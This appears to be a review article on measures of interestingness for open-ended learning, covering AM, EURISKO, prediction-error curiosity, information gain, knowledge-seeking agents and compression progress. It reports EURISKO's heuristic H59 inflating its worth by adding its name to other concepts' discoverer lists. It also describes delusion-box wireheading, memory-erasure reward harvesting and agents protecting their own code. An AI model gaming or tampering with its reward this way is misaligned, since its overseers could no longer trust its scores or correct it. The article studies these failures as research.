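# Defining interestingness for open-ended learning systems: compression progress, novelty and language-model judges

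## What a measure of interestingness has to do

Open-ended learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. Most learning systems have a target, such as winning at chess or matching the labels in a set of images. An open-ended system may invent mathematical conjectures, write programs or set itself tasks in a simulated world, and nothing outside the system determines which of these deserve more work. It therefore needs a measure of interestingness, which is a rule that scores an artefact, a task or an experience by how much further effort it deserves.

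Researchers have proposed many measures of interestingness. Some score an event by how badly a model predicted it, some by how much the model improved afterwards, and some score a result by how much it differs from earlier ones. More recently, researchers have asked large language models whether an idea is worth pursuing. These measures often disagree, and several fail in odd ways once a system gets good at scoring high on them.

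### The loop

Open-ended systems repeatedly generate candidates, select some, learn from those and store the results, so each round has a larger stock to build on. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) reduce this cycle to two phases, learning and generation. They think the field understands learning well and that generation remains the open problem. Careless generation is harmful. For example, a language model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to degrade, an effect known as model collapse. The system therefore needs a way to select candidates it can still learn from.

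An early program, AM, is small enough to show the whole cycle clearly. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) gave the program 115 elementary concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with a couple of dozen slots, such as "definition", "examples" and "worth", most of them blank. The heuristics proposed tasks, such as filling in examples of a concept, and supplied reasons for doing them. AM used these reasons to set priorities and repeatedly carried out the highest-priority task. It then discarded uninteresting results and added mildly interesting ones to an existing record. A very interesting result became a new concept, with blank slots that led to more tasks.

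Lenat described AM's sole aim as maximising the interestingness of its own activities, and it had no target theorem. Starting from sets, it reached natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It also defined exponentiation, but stopped exploring it after finding no obvious properties.

Selection matters in such a program because every new concept multiplies the possible next steps. Treating all concepts as equally worthwhile, Lenat wrote, threatened to be "combinatorial dynamite". He tried a mild version of this. When he set all the worth numbers equal at the start, AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse. When he replaced an elaborate worth score with five components by a single number per concept, little changed. So AM needed some ranking, and a crude one served nearly as well as a refined one. (The experiment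 says little about having no measure at all, since the heuristics went on adjusting the numbers during the run.)

Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that AI agents now produce conjectures and research ideas faster than anyone can read them, which makes selection the bottleneck.

### A room with four things in it

A robot with no assigned task is in a room with a blank wall, a screen of static, a door and a thousand blocks. The door's latch opens only if the robot lifts the handle before pushing. The blocks are identical except for a small scratch in a random place on each. Most people would say that the robot should try the door. The difficulty is writing a rule that gives this answer and still gives sensible answers once the robot has mastered the latch.

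Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn such a rule into behaviour. A learner, or agent, takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward usually comes from an outside task, such as points in a game, but an agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) separates two components. One computes the intrinsic reward by measuring how much the agent's model of the world has improved. The other is a reinforcement learner that searches for the actions expected to bring the most future reward. Because this learner receives only a number, it will do more of whatever raises that number, whether or not it has discovered anything.

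Two quantities from information theory make the room more precise. Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. If its possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and an outcome that is certain has 0, so each look at the blank wall supplies 0 bits. If the screen has 10,000 pixels, each independently black or white with equal chance, every frame supplies 10,000 bits, and watching longer does not reduce that number.

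Description length applies to a particular body of data. It is the number of bits needed to store the data, including the model that encodes it. The model has to count, because otherwise a "model" that simply contained a copy of the data would pass for a perfect explanation. Suppose the robot handles the latch in 1,000 random ways and the door opens about half the time. Given a record of the actions, storing the outcomes one by one takes about 1,000 bits. If the rule of the latch takes 60 bits to write down, the robot can store the rule instead, since the outcomes follow from it, and so save 940 bits. (The figures here are invented.)

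No rule does anything similar for the static, and the blocks fall in between. Suppose a full description of one block takes 510 bits, 10 of which give the position of the scratch. Storing a thousand blocks separately takes 510,000 bits, while storing the common shape once and then only the scratches takes 10,500. The saving is large, but the robot learns the shape after a handful of blocks, and each block after that adds 10 bits that no model can remove.

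### Four senses of "interesting"

In everyday use, "interesting" can mean at least four things. An event is surprising if the observer's model gave it a low probability. It is learnable if studying it makes later observations easier to predict. It is new if it resembles nothing in the archive, the stored collection of earlier artefacts, tasks or behaviours. And it may be worth a person's attention, which depends on people as much as on the event.

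| | Surprising | Learnable | New | Worth a person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | no | nothing left after a glance | once | no |
| Static | in every frame | no | every frame differs | no |
| Latch | until the robot knows the rule | yes | at first | probably |
| Blocks | barely | the shape, quickly | each one, by a scratch | perhaps one or two |

Most proposed measures formalise one of these columns. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), for example, equates interestingness with the steepness of the learning curve, or how fast an observer is getting better at compressing its data, which is a version of "learnable". Novelty search formalises "new" by scoring a candidate on its distance from earlier ones.

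Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, combine two senses in a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts and keeps a statistical model of the sequence. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, a penalty for error, when the model built from the first t artefacts predicts the artefact at a later time T. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is some still later T′ with

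E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E denotes the expected value. In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that a longer history always improves the prediction of the same artefact. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

The static fails because it stops being novel once the observer has worked out that every pixel is a coin toss. From then on, the expected loss stays flat. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels is more novel, but it is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. "Novelty" here means growing unpredictability, which is closer to the "surprising" column than to the "new" one.

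Hughes and colleagues account for the fourth column through the choice of loss, which determines which features of an artefact the observer tries to predict. They also make the whole definition relative to the observer. A series of aircraft designs is novel to a mouse, which cannot learn from it, and learnable but not novel to an alien with vast knowledge. For a student of aerospace engineering it is both novel and learnable. This is sensible, but it leaves open which loss to use. An observer whose loss counts the positions of scratches will rate the thousand blocks quite differently from one whose loss counts shapes, and the two inequalities give no reason to prefer either loss. Hughes and colleagues answer that humans are the pre-eminent observers, so one still has to find out what humans care about.

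Gangloff addresses that question for mathematics. A machine could list true statements forever, but mathematicians would want hardly any of them. Gangloff therefore treats what they single out, such as the theorems they name or mark as main results, as evidence of what interests them. Everything else is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants, and Gangloff thinks every proxy in current use has obvious counterexamples.

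### Optimising against a measure

A proxy with counterexamples may do little harm until a system searches for high scores. The system can then optimise against the measure, which means raising the score without producing what the score was meant to stand for, a pattern familiar from Goodhart's law.

Lenat found a clear example of this in EURISKO, the successor to AM. EURISKO treated its own heuristics as concepts, so it could write new ones, modify old ones and give each a Worth between 0 and 1000, which was meant to reflect how useful it had been. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly reached 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

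Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their "My Creator" slots. The two accounts agree on the substance, but Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so the article is not independent confirmation.

EURISKO's way of selecting rules is enough to explain H59, without any intent to deceive. The program generated variants and favoured the ones with high Worth, and a rule could get high Worth more easily by being listed as a discoverer than by discovering anything. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually made a small layer of the code inaccessible to the rules.

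A scoring system can be safe from tampering and still reward the wrong thing. EURISKO also designed fleets for a war game called Traveller, and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight as before. This exploited the rules without tampering with the scoring. Lenat did not mind such loopholes, since he wanted to win a tournament, not learn about naval warfare. If a navy had wanted design advice, the same fleet would have been a case of optimising against the measure.

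Lenat also reviewed EURISKO's Traveller runs about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. A system that is supposed to run without a final goal or supervision has no one to make such corrections. H59 is a single anecdote from a slow machine, but a stronger optimiser should find this sort of shortcut sooner.

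AM declined for another reason. According to Johnson, the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Nobody reports that AM gamed its ratings. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute its limits to an apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. It was applying rules for judging sets to concepts far removed from sets. A measure can therefore fail without being gamed, if the system moves on to concepts the measure was not designed to judge.

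This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. An objective that only penalises harm is easy to satisfy by doing nothing, like the robot that faces the blank wall all day. A positive objective also rewards good outcomes, so it has to define what counts as good, and novelty and discovery are plausible ingredients. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, suggests that a future shaped by all human values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience for ever. Adding a poor measure of novelty would not help much, since it could count experiences that differ only by a scratch as novel. The entry also holds that the things people value for their own sake do not reduce to one another. If so, even an excellent measure of interestingness could supply only part of a positive objective.

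### Four tests

A measure can seem to work on ordinary candidates and still fail when a system optimises for it, so the useful test cases are the ones a strong optimiser would find. Four such cases recur throughout the subject.

- The noise test: does the measure keep rewarding pure randomness, from which an agent can learn nothing? The robot fails it by settling down in front of the static.
- The trivial-variation test: does the measure keep rewarding endless small changes to what the agent already knows? Here the danger is the pile of blocks. EURISKO had a relative of this problem, since its "new" concepts often turned out to be equivalent to old ones, and Lenat had to add a check for it.
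- The manufactured-puzzle test: can the agent earn reward by making pointless secrets and then solving them? The robot might lay out the blocks according to an arbitrary code, delete its record of the code and work it out again. This is harder to rule out than static, because the pattern is real and the robot does learn it.
- The tampering test: can the agent earn reward by altering its inputs, its learner or its judge? The robot could hang a picture in front of its own camera, or erase what it knows about the latch so as to have the pleasure of learning it twice. H59 belongs here, because it falsified the records on which its score depended.

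## Surprise and information gain

The simplest measure of interestingness is how badly the agent's model predicted an event. If the model gave the event probability p, the event's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An event with probability one half scores 1 bit, one with probability 1% scores about 6.6 bits, and a certain event scores 0. An agent that receives surprisal as its intrinsic reward seeks out whatever its model predicts poorly. If the model improves there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

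Schmidhuber described an agent of this kind in 1990. A neural network predicted the agent's next inputs from its past actions and inputs, and part of the agent's reward was proportional to the network's errors. Schmidhuber later pointed out that the design assumed the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. Pathak and colleagues revived interest in the approach in 2017, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

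The largest early trial came a year later, when Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments. The reward at time t was

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t),

where x_t is the agent's observation, a_t its action, and φ a network that reduces an image to a shorter list of features. (In practice they used the squared distance between predicted and actual features, which is the same thing, up to constants, if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.) The agents received no points from the games and no signal that a game had ended.

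Many of the curious agents learned to play anyway. Depending on the features, the curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 70% or 75% of the 48 Atari games, though it did worse in a few. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and every hit leaves a more complicated pattern. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so it tries to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agent succeeds partly because designers lay out their games so that exploring tends to earn points.

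### The noisy television

Randomness caused no visible trouble in those games, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze where it might. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, it never got there. When also rewarded for prediction error, it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features they tried, although some agents reached the goal consistently if the run was long enough. These agents still had the goal reward to draw them away from the screen, which an agent driven only by curiosity would lack.

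Even for a perfect model, the average surprisal of a random event equals its entropy. In the robot's room, the latch gives a reward of about 1 bit per try until the robot knows the rule, and nothing afterwards. The static gives 10,000 bits per frame however long the robot watches, so a better optimiser only makes the robot settle on it sooner. A weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can produce the same attraction without true randomness, because the reward depends on how badly the model predicts, regardless of the reason.

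*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) isolates the effect in a grid of 900 cells, each showing the agent a picture made of 200 binary pixels. The pictures are fixed in one half of the grid and randomly redrawn on every visit in the other. After 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, an agent rewarded for prediction error still had an error of 7.11 on the fixed half. A predictor that answers "one half" for every pixel would score 7.07 there, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. Rewarding improvement in prediction, another way to handle noise, reduced the error to 2.94. The grid is a toy environment designed to contain this trap, but it shows how completely an agent can fail.

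Several fixes change what the agent has to predict. One trains the features on a side task, which is to guess the agent's action from the images before and after it. Features that help with this guess should describe things the agent can affect, so they leave out a television that flickers by itself. They still include a television with a remote control, because the agent's own action changes the picture. Features trained this way were one of the two types used in the maze.

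Another repair, random network distillation, does not predict dynamics at all. Instead, a network learns to imitate the output of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on each observation. The agent's bonus is the imitation error, which is high for unfamiliar observations and should fall with practice. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a case that is a problem for any bonus for unfamiliar images. A television that shows an endless series of new images can hold the agent forever, although one that switches among a few preset images cannot. The paper suggests rewarding the agent for changes in prediction error as it moves, so that turning away from the screen cancels any reward it gained by turning towards it.

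*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains the features to be similar for neighbouring frames. The representations of a television showing random images then converge to their average, which is easy to predict. Presumably this can also blur fast changes that matter.

Other methods try to estimate the noise, or compare several models of the same world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention rewards for disagreement among such models. Models trained on enough static all predict that each pixel is equally likely to be on or off, while models that haven't yet learned the latch make different predictions about it. Rewarding disagreement comes close to a more principled measure.

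### What an observation teaches

Suppose a learner has a set of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h). After an observation o, Bayes' rule changes this to p(h | o). Information gain, or Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and the beliefs before:

IG(o) = Σ_h p(h | o) log₂ [p(h | o) / p(h)].

Information gain is zero when an observation does not change the agent's beliefs, however improbable the observation was. A 1995 agent received a reward of this type, computed on its predictions of the next event, and Schmidhuber reports that it explored better than random action.

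The learner can also calculate its expected information gain before making an observation. This is the expected surprisal, which equals the entropy of the learner's prediction, minus the noise, which is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis.

A predictor that knows a coin is fair has 1 bit of surprisal on every toss but gains no information about the coin's bias. A learner that considers every bias θ (the probability of heads) from 0 to 1 equally likely predicts heads with probability one half, so its expected surprisal on the first toss is also 1 bit. If it knew θ, its expected surprisal would be 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one, with an average of 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, over all biases. The learner therefore expects to gain the difference, about 0.28 bits of information about θ, from the first toss.

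The learner gains less information from later tosses. After n tosses, the width of the uncertainty about θ is proportional to 1/√n, so the n-th toss narrows it by a factor of about √((n − 1)/n). The gain is ½ ln(n/(n − 1)), or roughly 1/(2n) nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) This approximation is poor for the first few tosses but good after that. The tenth toss yields about 0.06 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. The learner expects to gain about 4.4 bits from a thousand tosses, whereas the total surprisal of a thousand tosses of a known fair coin is 1,000 bits.

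The gain never quite reaches zero, but it becomes so small that almost anything else is a better use of time. How soon this happens depends heavily on the hypotheses the robot starts with. If it treats the 10,000 pixels of static as 10,000 separate coins of unknown bias, the expected gain from the first frame is nearly 2,800 bits, far more than the 60-bit rule of the latch, and the gain takes about 7,200 frames to fall below 1 bit a frame. If it assumes that all the pixels share one bias, the expected gain is about 6 bits from the first frame and about half a bit from the second.

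### Agents that seek knowledge

The purest form of this idea comes from work on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment at once, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans to maximize reward. No computer could run it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole world optimally, so the agent needs no teacher. He proved that, under certain conditions on how far ahead the agent plans, it eventually acts as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

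Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the later versions in a common notation. The agent holds a set of candidate environments ν with weights w_ν, and its prediction for the next observation e is the mixture

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e).

An observation e can be uncertain because the agent does not know which environment is the true one, or because the true environment is itself random. The Shannon agent's utility is its surprisal, −log ξ, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler agent's utility is the entropy of its weights over possible environments before the observation minus their entropy afterwards, which measures only what the agent has learned about its environment.

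An agent that could be in either of two worlds has two buttons. Button A shows a random 0 or 1 in both worlds. Button B always shows 0 in one world and always shows 1 in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, the Shannon agent expects 1 bit of reward from either button. One press of B reveals which world it is in, after which B yields nothing while A still yields 1 bit per press, so the Shannon agent eventually presses only A. If it starts out 90% sure of one world, it expects only 0.47 bits from B, and a short-sighted Shannon agent never presses B. The Kullback–Leibler agent gets no reward from A, because A's output doesn't help it tell the worlds apart, so it presses B.

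*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when every candidate environment is deterministic, all the uncertainty lies in the weights and the two agents coincide. That is why the original agent looked sound. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) credits both versions with strong asymptotic optimality across all deterministic computable environments, and says that noise distracts only the entropy-seeking one. Orseau acknowledged this flaw in a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television for ever.

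*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the Kullback–Leibler agent avoids the problem of treating noise as information. It also shows that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. In the paper's toy experiments, the agent behaved as expected.

The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose goal is to learn to predict everything could jump into a pit where every action leads to the same observation, and its predictions would be perfect from then on, as with the blank wall. The knowledge-seeking agent places no value on the pit, because nothing there can change its beliefs any further.

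Information gain can also guide only part of an agent's behaviour. Aslanides and colleagues describe an algorithm called BayesExp, which pursues ordinary reward but switches to the Kullback–Leibler agent's behaviour for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. The agent seeks knowledge in order to earn reward, so it does not have to decide which knowledge is worth having for its own sake.

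### The delusion box

EURISKO's heuristic H59 raised its score by falsifying the program's records. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies an idealised form of this problem. A device called the delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world with a program that determines what the box lets the agent observe. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, and Ring and Orseau ask which agents would reprogram it.

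A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box, because its reward arrives as part of its observations and it can set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to such a box existing, and r̄ the average reward it could earn without using the box. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least P. Not using it gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 if r̄ is 0.5.

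An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box if its goal refers only to observations and faking success is quicker than achieving it. It sets the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions sets the box to show something monotonous. Both agents have to stop observing the world to benefit from the box, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward and can keep observing the world.

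The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments that conflict with its observations. It may try the box, since the box is part of the world it is learning about. But once it knows how the box works, an output it programmed itself rules out nothing, because that output would be the same whatever the world outside the box was like. To learn more, it has to let the real observations through. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought, though he was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

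*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes another solution, which is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that knows it has hung a picture in front of its own camera has no reason to count the picture as scenery. The method needs an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems. For example, it could shoot itself while trying to dry its hair because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

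Ring and Orseau offer "statements" with supporting arguments and do not claim to have proved them all as theorems. Their setting is also deterministic, and their knowledge-seeking agent favours improbable observations, like the Shannon agent. In a noisy world such an agent has no need of a box, because a detuned television will do. Orseau accepted that one could call this self-delusion as well. If the box could toss coins, this agent would have a lasting use for it after all, while the Kullback–Leibler agent still would not. (That last step is an inference from the definitions, not a result in the paper.)

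In a second version of the problem, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent, which already has all the reward it can get, then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it still has a reason to explore. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for building artificial general intelligence. This conclusion seems premature, because they argue only that the agent faithfully pursues its own utility function, which doesn't help people who want it to pursue something other than knowledge.

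### Without unlimited computation

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent carries out the Bayesian calculation exactly. Aslanides and colleagues stress that the algorithms are models of rational behaviour, not practical learning methods.

A learner can stop gaining information from a predictable sequence if its hypotheses don't include the true rule. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the learner considers only fixed biases. Its estimate settles at one half and its information gain fades as it would for a fair coin, so it stops exploring a sequence that a one-line rule predicts perfectly. Schmidhuber makes the same criticism of the 1995 agent, using the digits of π. A short program generates them all, but a simple statistical learner predicts them no better than chance and finds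 nothing to learn.

Limited memory causes the opposite error. A learner that in effect remembers only the last N tosses never becomes certain of the bias, so it always expects to gain roughly 1/(2N) nats from the next toss. With N = 50, this is a negligible 0.01 nats for one coin, but for 10,000 pixels with separate biases it is 100 nats (about 144 bits) per frame, and the robot goes back to watching the static indefinitely. Neural networks carry a similar risk because their weights keep shifting as they train on noise, and the size of the shift does not show whether the network has learned anything.

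The distinction between uncertainty and noise still holds. When the hypotheses are few and explicit, it can be drawn exactly, and statisticians use expected information gain in this way to choose experiments. In large models it can only be approximated, for example by the disagreement among several networks, and a strong optimiser is rewarded for finding the places where the approximation is wrong.

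### Four tests, and a thousand scratches

Prediction error fails the noise test outright. Information gain passes it for an ideal learner, but only after a delay that depends on the learner's hypotheses. It can fail the test if the learner forgets.

On the tampering test, the delusion box argument covers false inputs but not false memories. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. Suppose the robot erases what it knows about the latch and learns it again. If its reward is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs, it loses exactly as much reward in the erasure as it gains in relearning, provided that reward is counted during both. If its reward is the divergence between old and new beliefs, it gains reward both times, because a divergence is never negative. The two definitions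 agree on average for genuine observations, so the difference is easy to overlook. The agent also receives the full divergence reward when misleading evidence makes it sure of something false.

The manufactured-puzzle test also separates ideal agents from real ones. An ideal agent gains nothing from solving a code it invented, since it already knows the answer. A real agent can delete the answer and then gain information by solving the code. Without deleting anything, it can also run a program whose output it can't quickly predict, such as one that prints digits of π from a remote starting point. An agent with unlimited computation would gain no information from that output, but a bounded agent learns something from every digit and can keep generating more indefinitely.

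Trivial variation is the hardest of the four because even the ideal agent fails. Unlike static, the scratches on the blocks stay where they are, so looking at a scratch improves the robot's prediction of what it will see when it picks up the same block again. If its hypotheses include the position of every scratch, each block yields 10 bits and the thousand blocks yield 10,000, against 60 for the latch. Those bits are all true, new and learnable, and information gain gives them the same weight as bits about the door. A designer could exclude the scratches by restricting the hypotheses to general rules, but that means deciding in advance which facts are worth knowing.

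## Learning progress and compression progress

Static never becomes easier to predict, and the robot has nothing more to learn from a latch it has mastered. A reward for improvement should therefore make the robot lose interest in both. In 1991, a year after the agent that sought out prediction errors, Schmidhuber described one that sought improvement. *Driven by Compression Progress* describes its two neural networks. The first predicted the agent's inputs, the second learned to predict how much the first would change, and the reward was proportional to the expected change. Noise gave the first network widely varying targets, but these hardly changed its weights in the long run, and the second network could learn to predict this.

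A network can change without improving, though, and the later theory instead uses compression progress, the number of bits saved in encoding the same data once the learner's model has improved. Learning progress, a looser and more practical related measure, is how much a learner's performance on a task has improved over a recent period.

### Counting the saved bits

The agent stores its entire history h, which contains every observation, action and reward so far. A compressor p is a program that can reproduce this history exactly. Its cost, C(p, h), is the number of bits it takes to write down the predictor and every place where the history departs from its predictions. Between times t and t + 1 the agent observes something new, and a learning algorithm replaces the old compressor p_t with a new one, p_{t+1}. The reward is

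r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) − C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).

Both terms use the same history, including the newest observation. When the robot works out the rule of the latch, the encoding of its 1,000 tries shrinks from 1,000 bits to 60, and the robot's reward is 940. If a frame of static arrives at the same moment, it adds 10,000 bits under either compressor. Comparing the old compressor on the old history with the new compressor on the new history would give 1,000 − 10,060, a penalty of 9,060 bits even though the robot had made a discovery. Using the new history for both gives 11,000 − 10,060, so the reward is still 940.

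Compression progress is measured by description length, which includes the size of the model. A system that measures progress only by error on its training data can fail the noise test, because a network with enough capacity could memorize a frame of static and be credited with 10,000 bits of progress.

Schmidhuber also gives a version that charges for computing time. If l(p) is the length of the compressor in bits and τ(p, h) is the number of steps it takes to reproduce the history, then

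C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h).

Halving the running time is worth one bit, so a program that is ten bits longer but 1,024 times faster costs the same.

Measuring the reward takes a lot of computation, because testing a compressor on the whole history takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber suggests doing some of the testing in "sleep" phases. One process improves the compressor while another chooses actions. The first issues a reward whenever a comparison finishes, which may be long after the action that produced the useful data. The working systems he reviews tested their models on only part of the history.

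An agent can learn where progress tends to come from. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes, where every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds white noise. The agent only needs the policy "open the next unopened red box", which it can apply in places it has never visited.

Compression progress does better than information gain on the trivial-variation test. If the robot notices the common shape after five blocks, the encoding of those blocks shrinks from 2,550 bits to 550, and the robot receives a reward of 2,000. After that, only the scratches are new, and no compressor can shorten them, so the robot gets no further reward from the pile.

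### Beauty and its rate of change

Schmidhuber applies the same formula to art, music, science and jokes. In his theory, among things an observer considers comparable, those the observer can encode in fewer bits are more beautiful to that observer. (One sentence of *Driven by Compression Progress* makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but the paper's examples only make sense if fewer bits mean more beauty.) An observer who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode a new face by how it differs from the prototype, so a face close to the prototype takes few bits to encode and is, on this theory, beautiful.

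Interestingness is then the rate at which beauty changes. If the observer needs C(D, t) bits to encode data D at time t, beauty is B(D, t) = −C(D, t) and interestingness is

I(D, t) = dB(D, t)/dt.

The blank wall always takes 0 bits to encode, and a frame of static always takes 10,000. The wall has the highest possible beauty on this scale, but both have zero interestingness because neither number changes. A screen that looks like static, except that its right half copies its left, also takes 10,000 bits at first. Once the observer notices the copying, the screen takes 5,000 bits for the left half and perhaps 20 for the rule. If the observer needs ten seconds to notice, beauty rises by an average of 498 bits per second during that time. It then stops rising, so the screen's interestingness drops to zero, although the screen is still far less beautiful than the wall.

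This account explains why a person might avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one in a completely unfamiliar idiom. It also makes interest depend on training. According to the paper, people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more because they can find regularities that others miss. But the evidence is thin. The paper calls much of its own support anecdotal and proposes experiments in which people would report whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. The one experimental result it cites on human attention concerns Bayesian surprise, which predicted some patterns in people's gaze better than certain earlier methods did.

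The journal The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live on a talk by Schmidhuber, objects that much creative work does the opposite of stripping things down. Fractals may underlie Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*, but viewers admire the painting rather than the short equations. Schmidhuber could answer that viewers enjoy discovering the regularity even if they can't state it. That answer is hard to test without a way to measure the bits a viewer saves.

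The pace of discovery may matter to people as well as the amount. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks starts from evidence that people value a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r/(1 + t). A person who can have 10 units now or 15 one step later takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to them now. Ten steps earlier, the same rewards were worth 0.91 and 1.25, so the person preferred to wait for the larger one. Such a person will rush through a painting or a puzzle and spoil some of the pleasure. Looks therefore conjectures that people prefer works that limit how fast they can make progress, even if the total progress is smaller. Schmidhuber's ideal agent adds up its rewards without discounting them, so it would have no such preference.

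### Learning progress in practice

Few systems can compress their whole past, so most use cheaper estimates. Oudeyer and Kaplan, who work on robots that develop as infants do, divide the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, with a separate predictor for each. When a region has collected enough examples, the robot splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. If ē(t) is the average of the most recent prediction errors in a region, its learning progress is

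LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t),

where τ is now a fixed delay. The robot usually acts in the region with the highest progress and occasionally picks one at random.

Measuring progress separately in each region keeps the robot from getting credit for just turning its head. When it turns from the static to the blank wall, its overall error falls sharply although it has learned nothing, but its error within each region stays the same. Regions are a rough substitute for Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new models be compared on the same data, and they work only as well as their boundaries. If one region contains both the latch and the static, the noise can hide the robot's progress on the latch.

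For an agent with a list of tasks, success rates are easier to track than prediction errors. In 2021 Kanitscheider and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent to obtain whatever item it was asked for. They kept two running averages of its success on each item, one that responded quickly to recent results and one that responded slowly, and had it practice more on the items where the two differed most. They rewarded the agent for obtaining items and used this measure of learning progress only to choose which items to ask for.

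In an example with invented success rates, the robot opens the latch in 10% of its attempts at first. Its success rate rises to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over four rounds of practice, then stays at 90%. After each round, the fast average moves halfway towards the latest success rate and the slow average moves a tenth of the way.

| Round | Success rate | Fast average | Slow average | Estimated progress |
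|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 50% | 35.0% | 15.8% | 19.2 points |
| 4 | 90% | 71.3% | 28.1% | 43.2 points |
| 5 | 90% | 80.6% | 34.3% | 46.3 points |
| 10 | 90% | 89.7% | 57.1% | 32.6 points |
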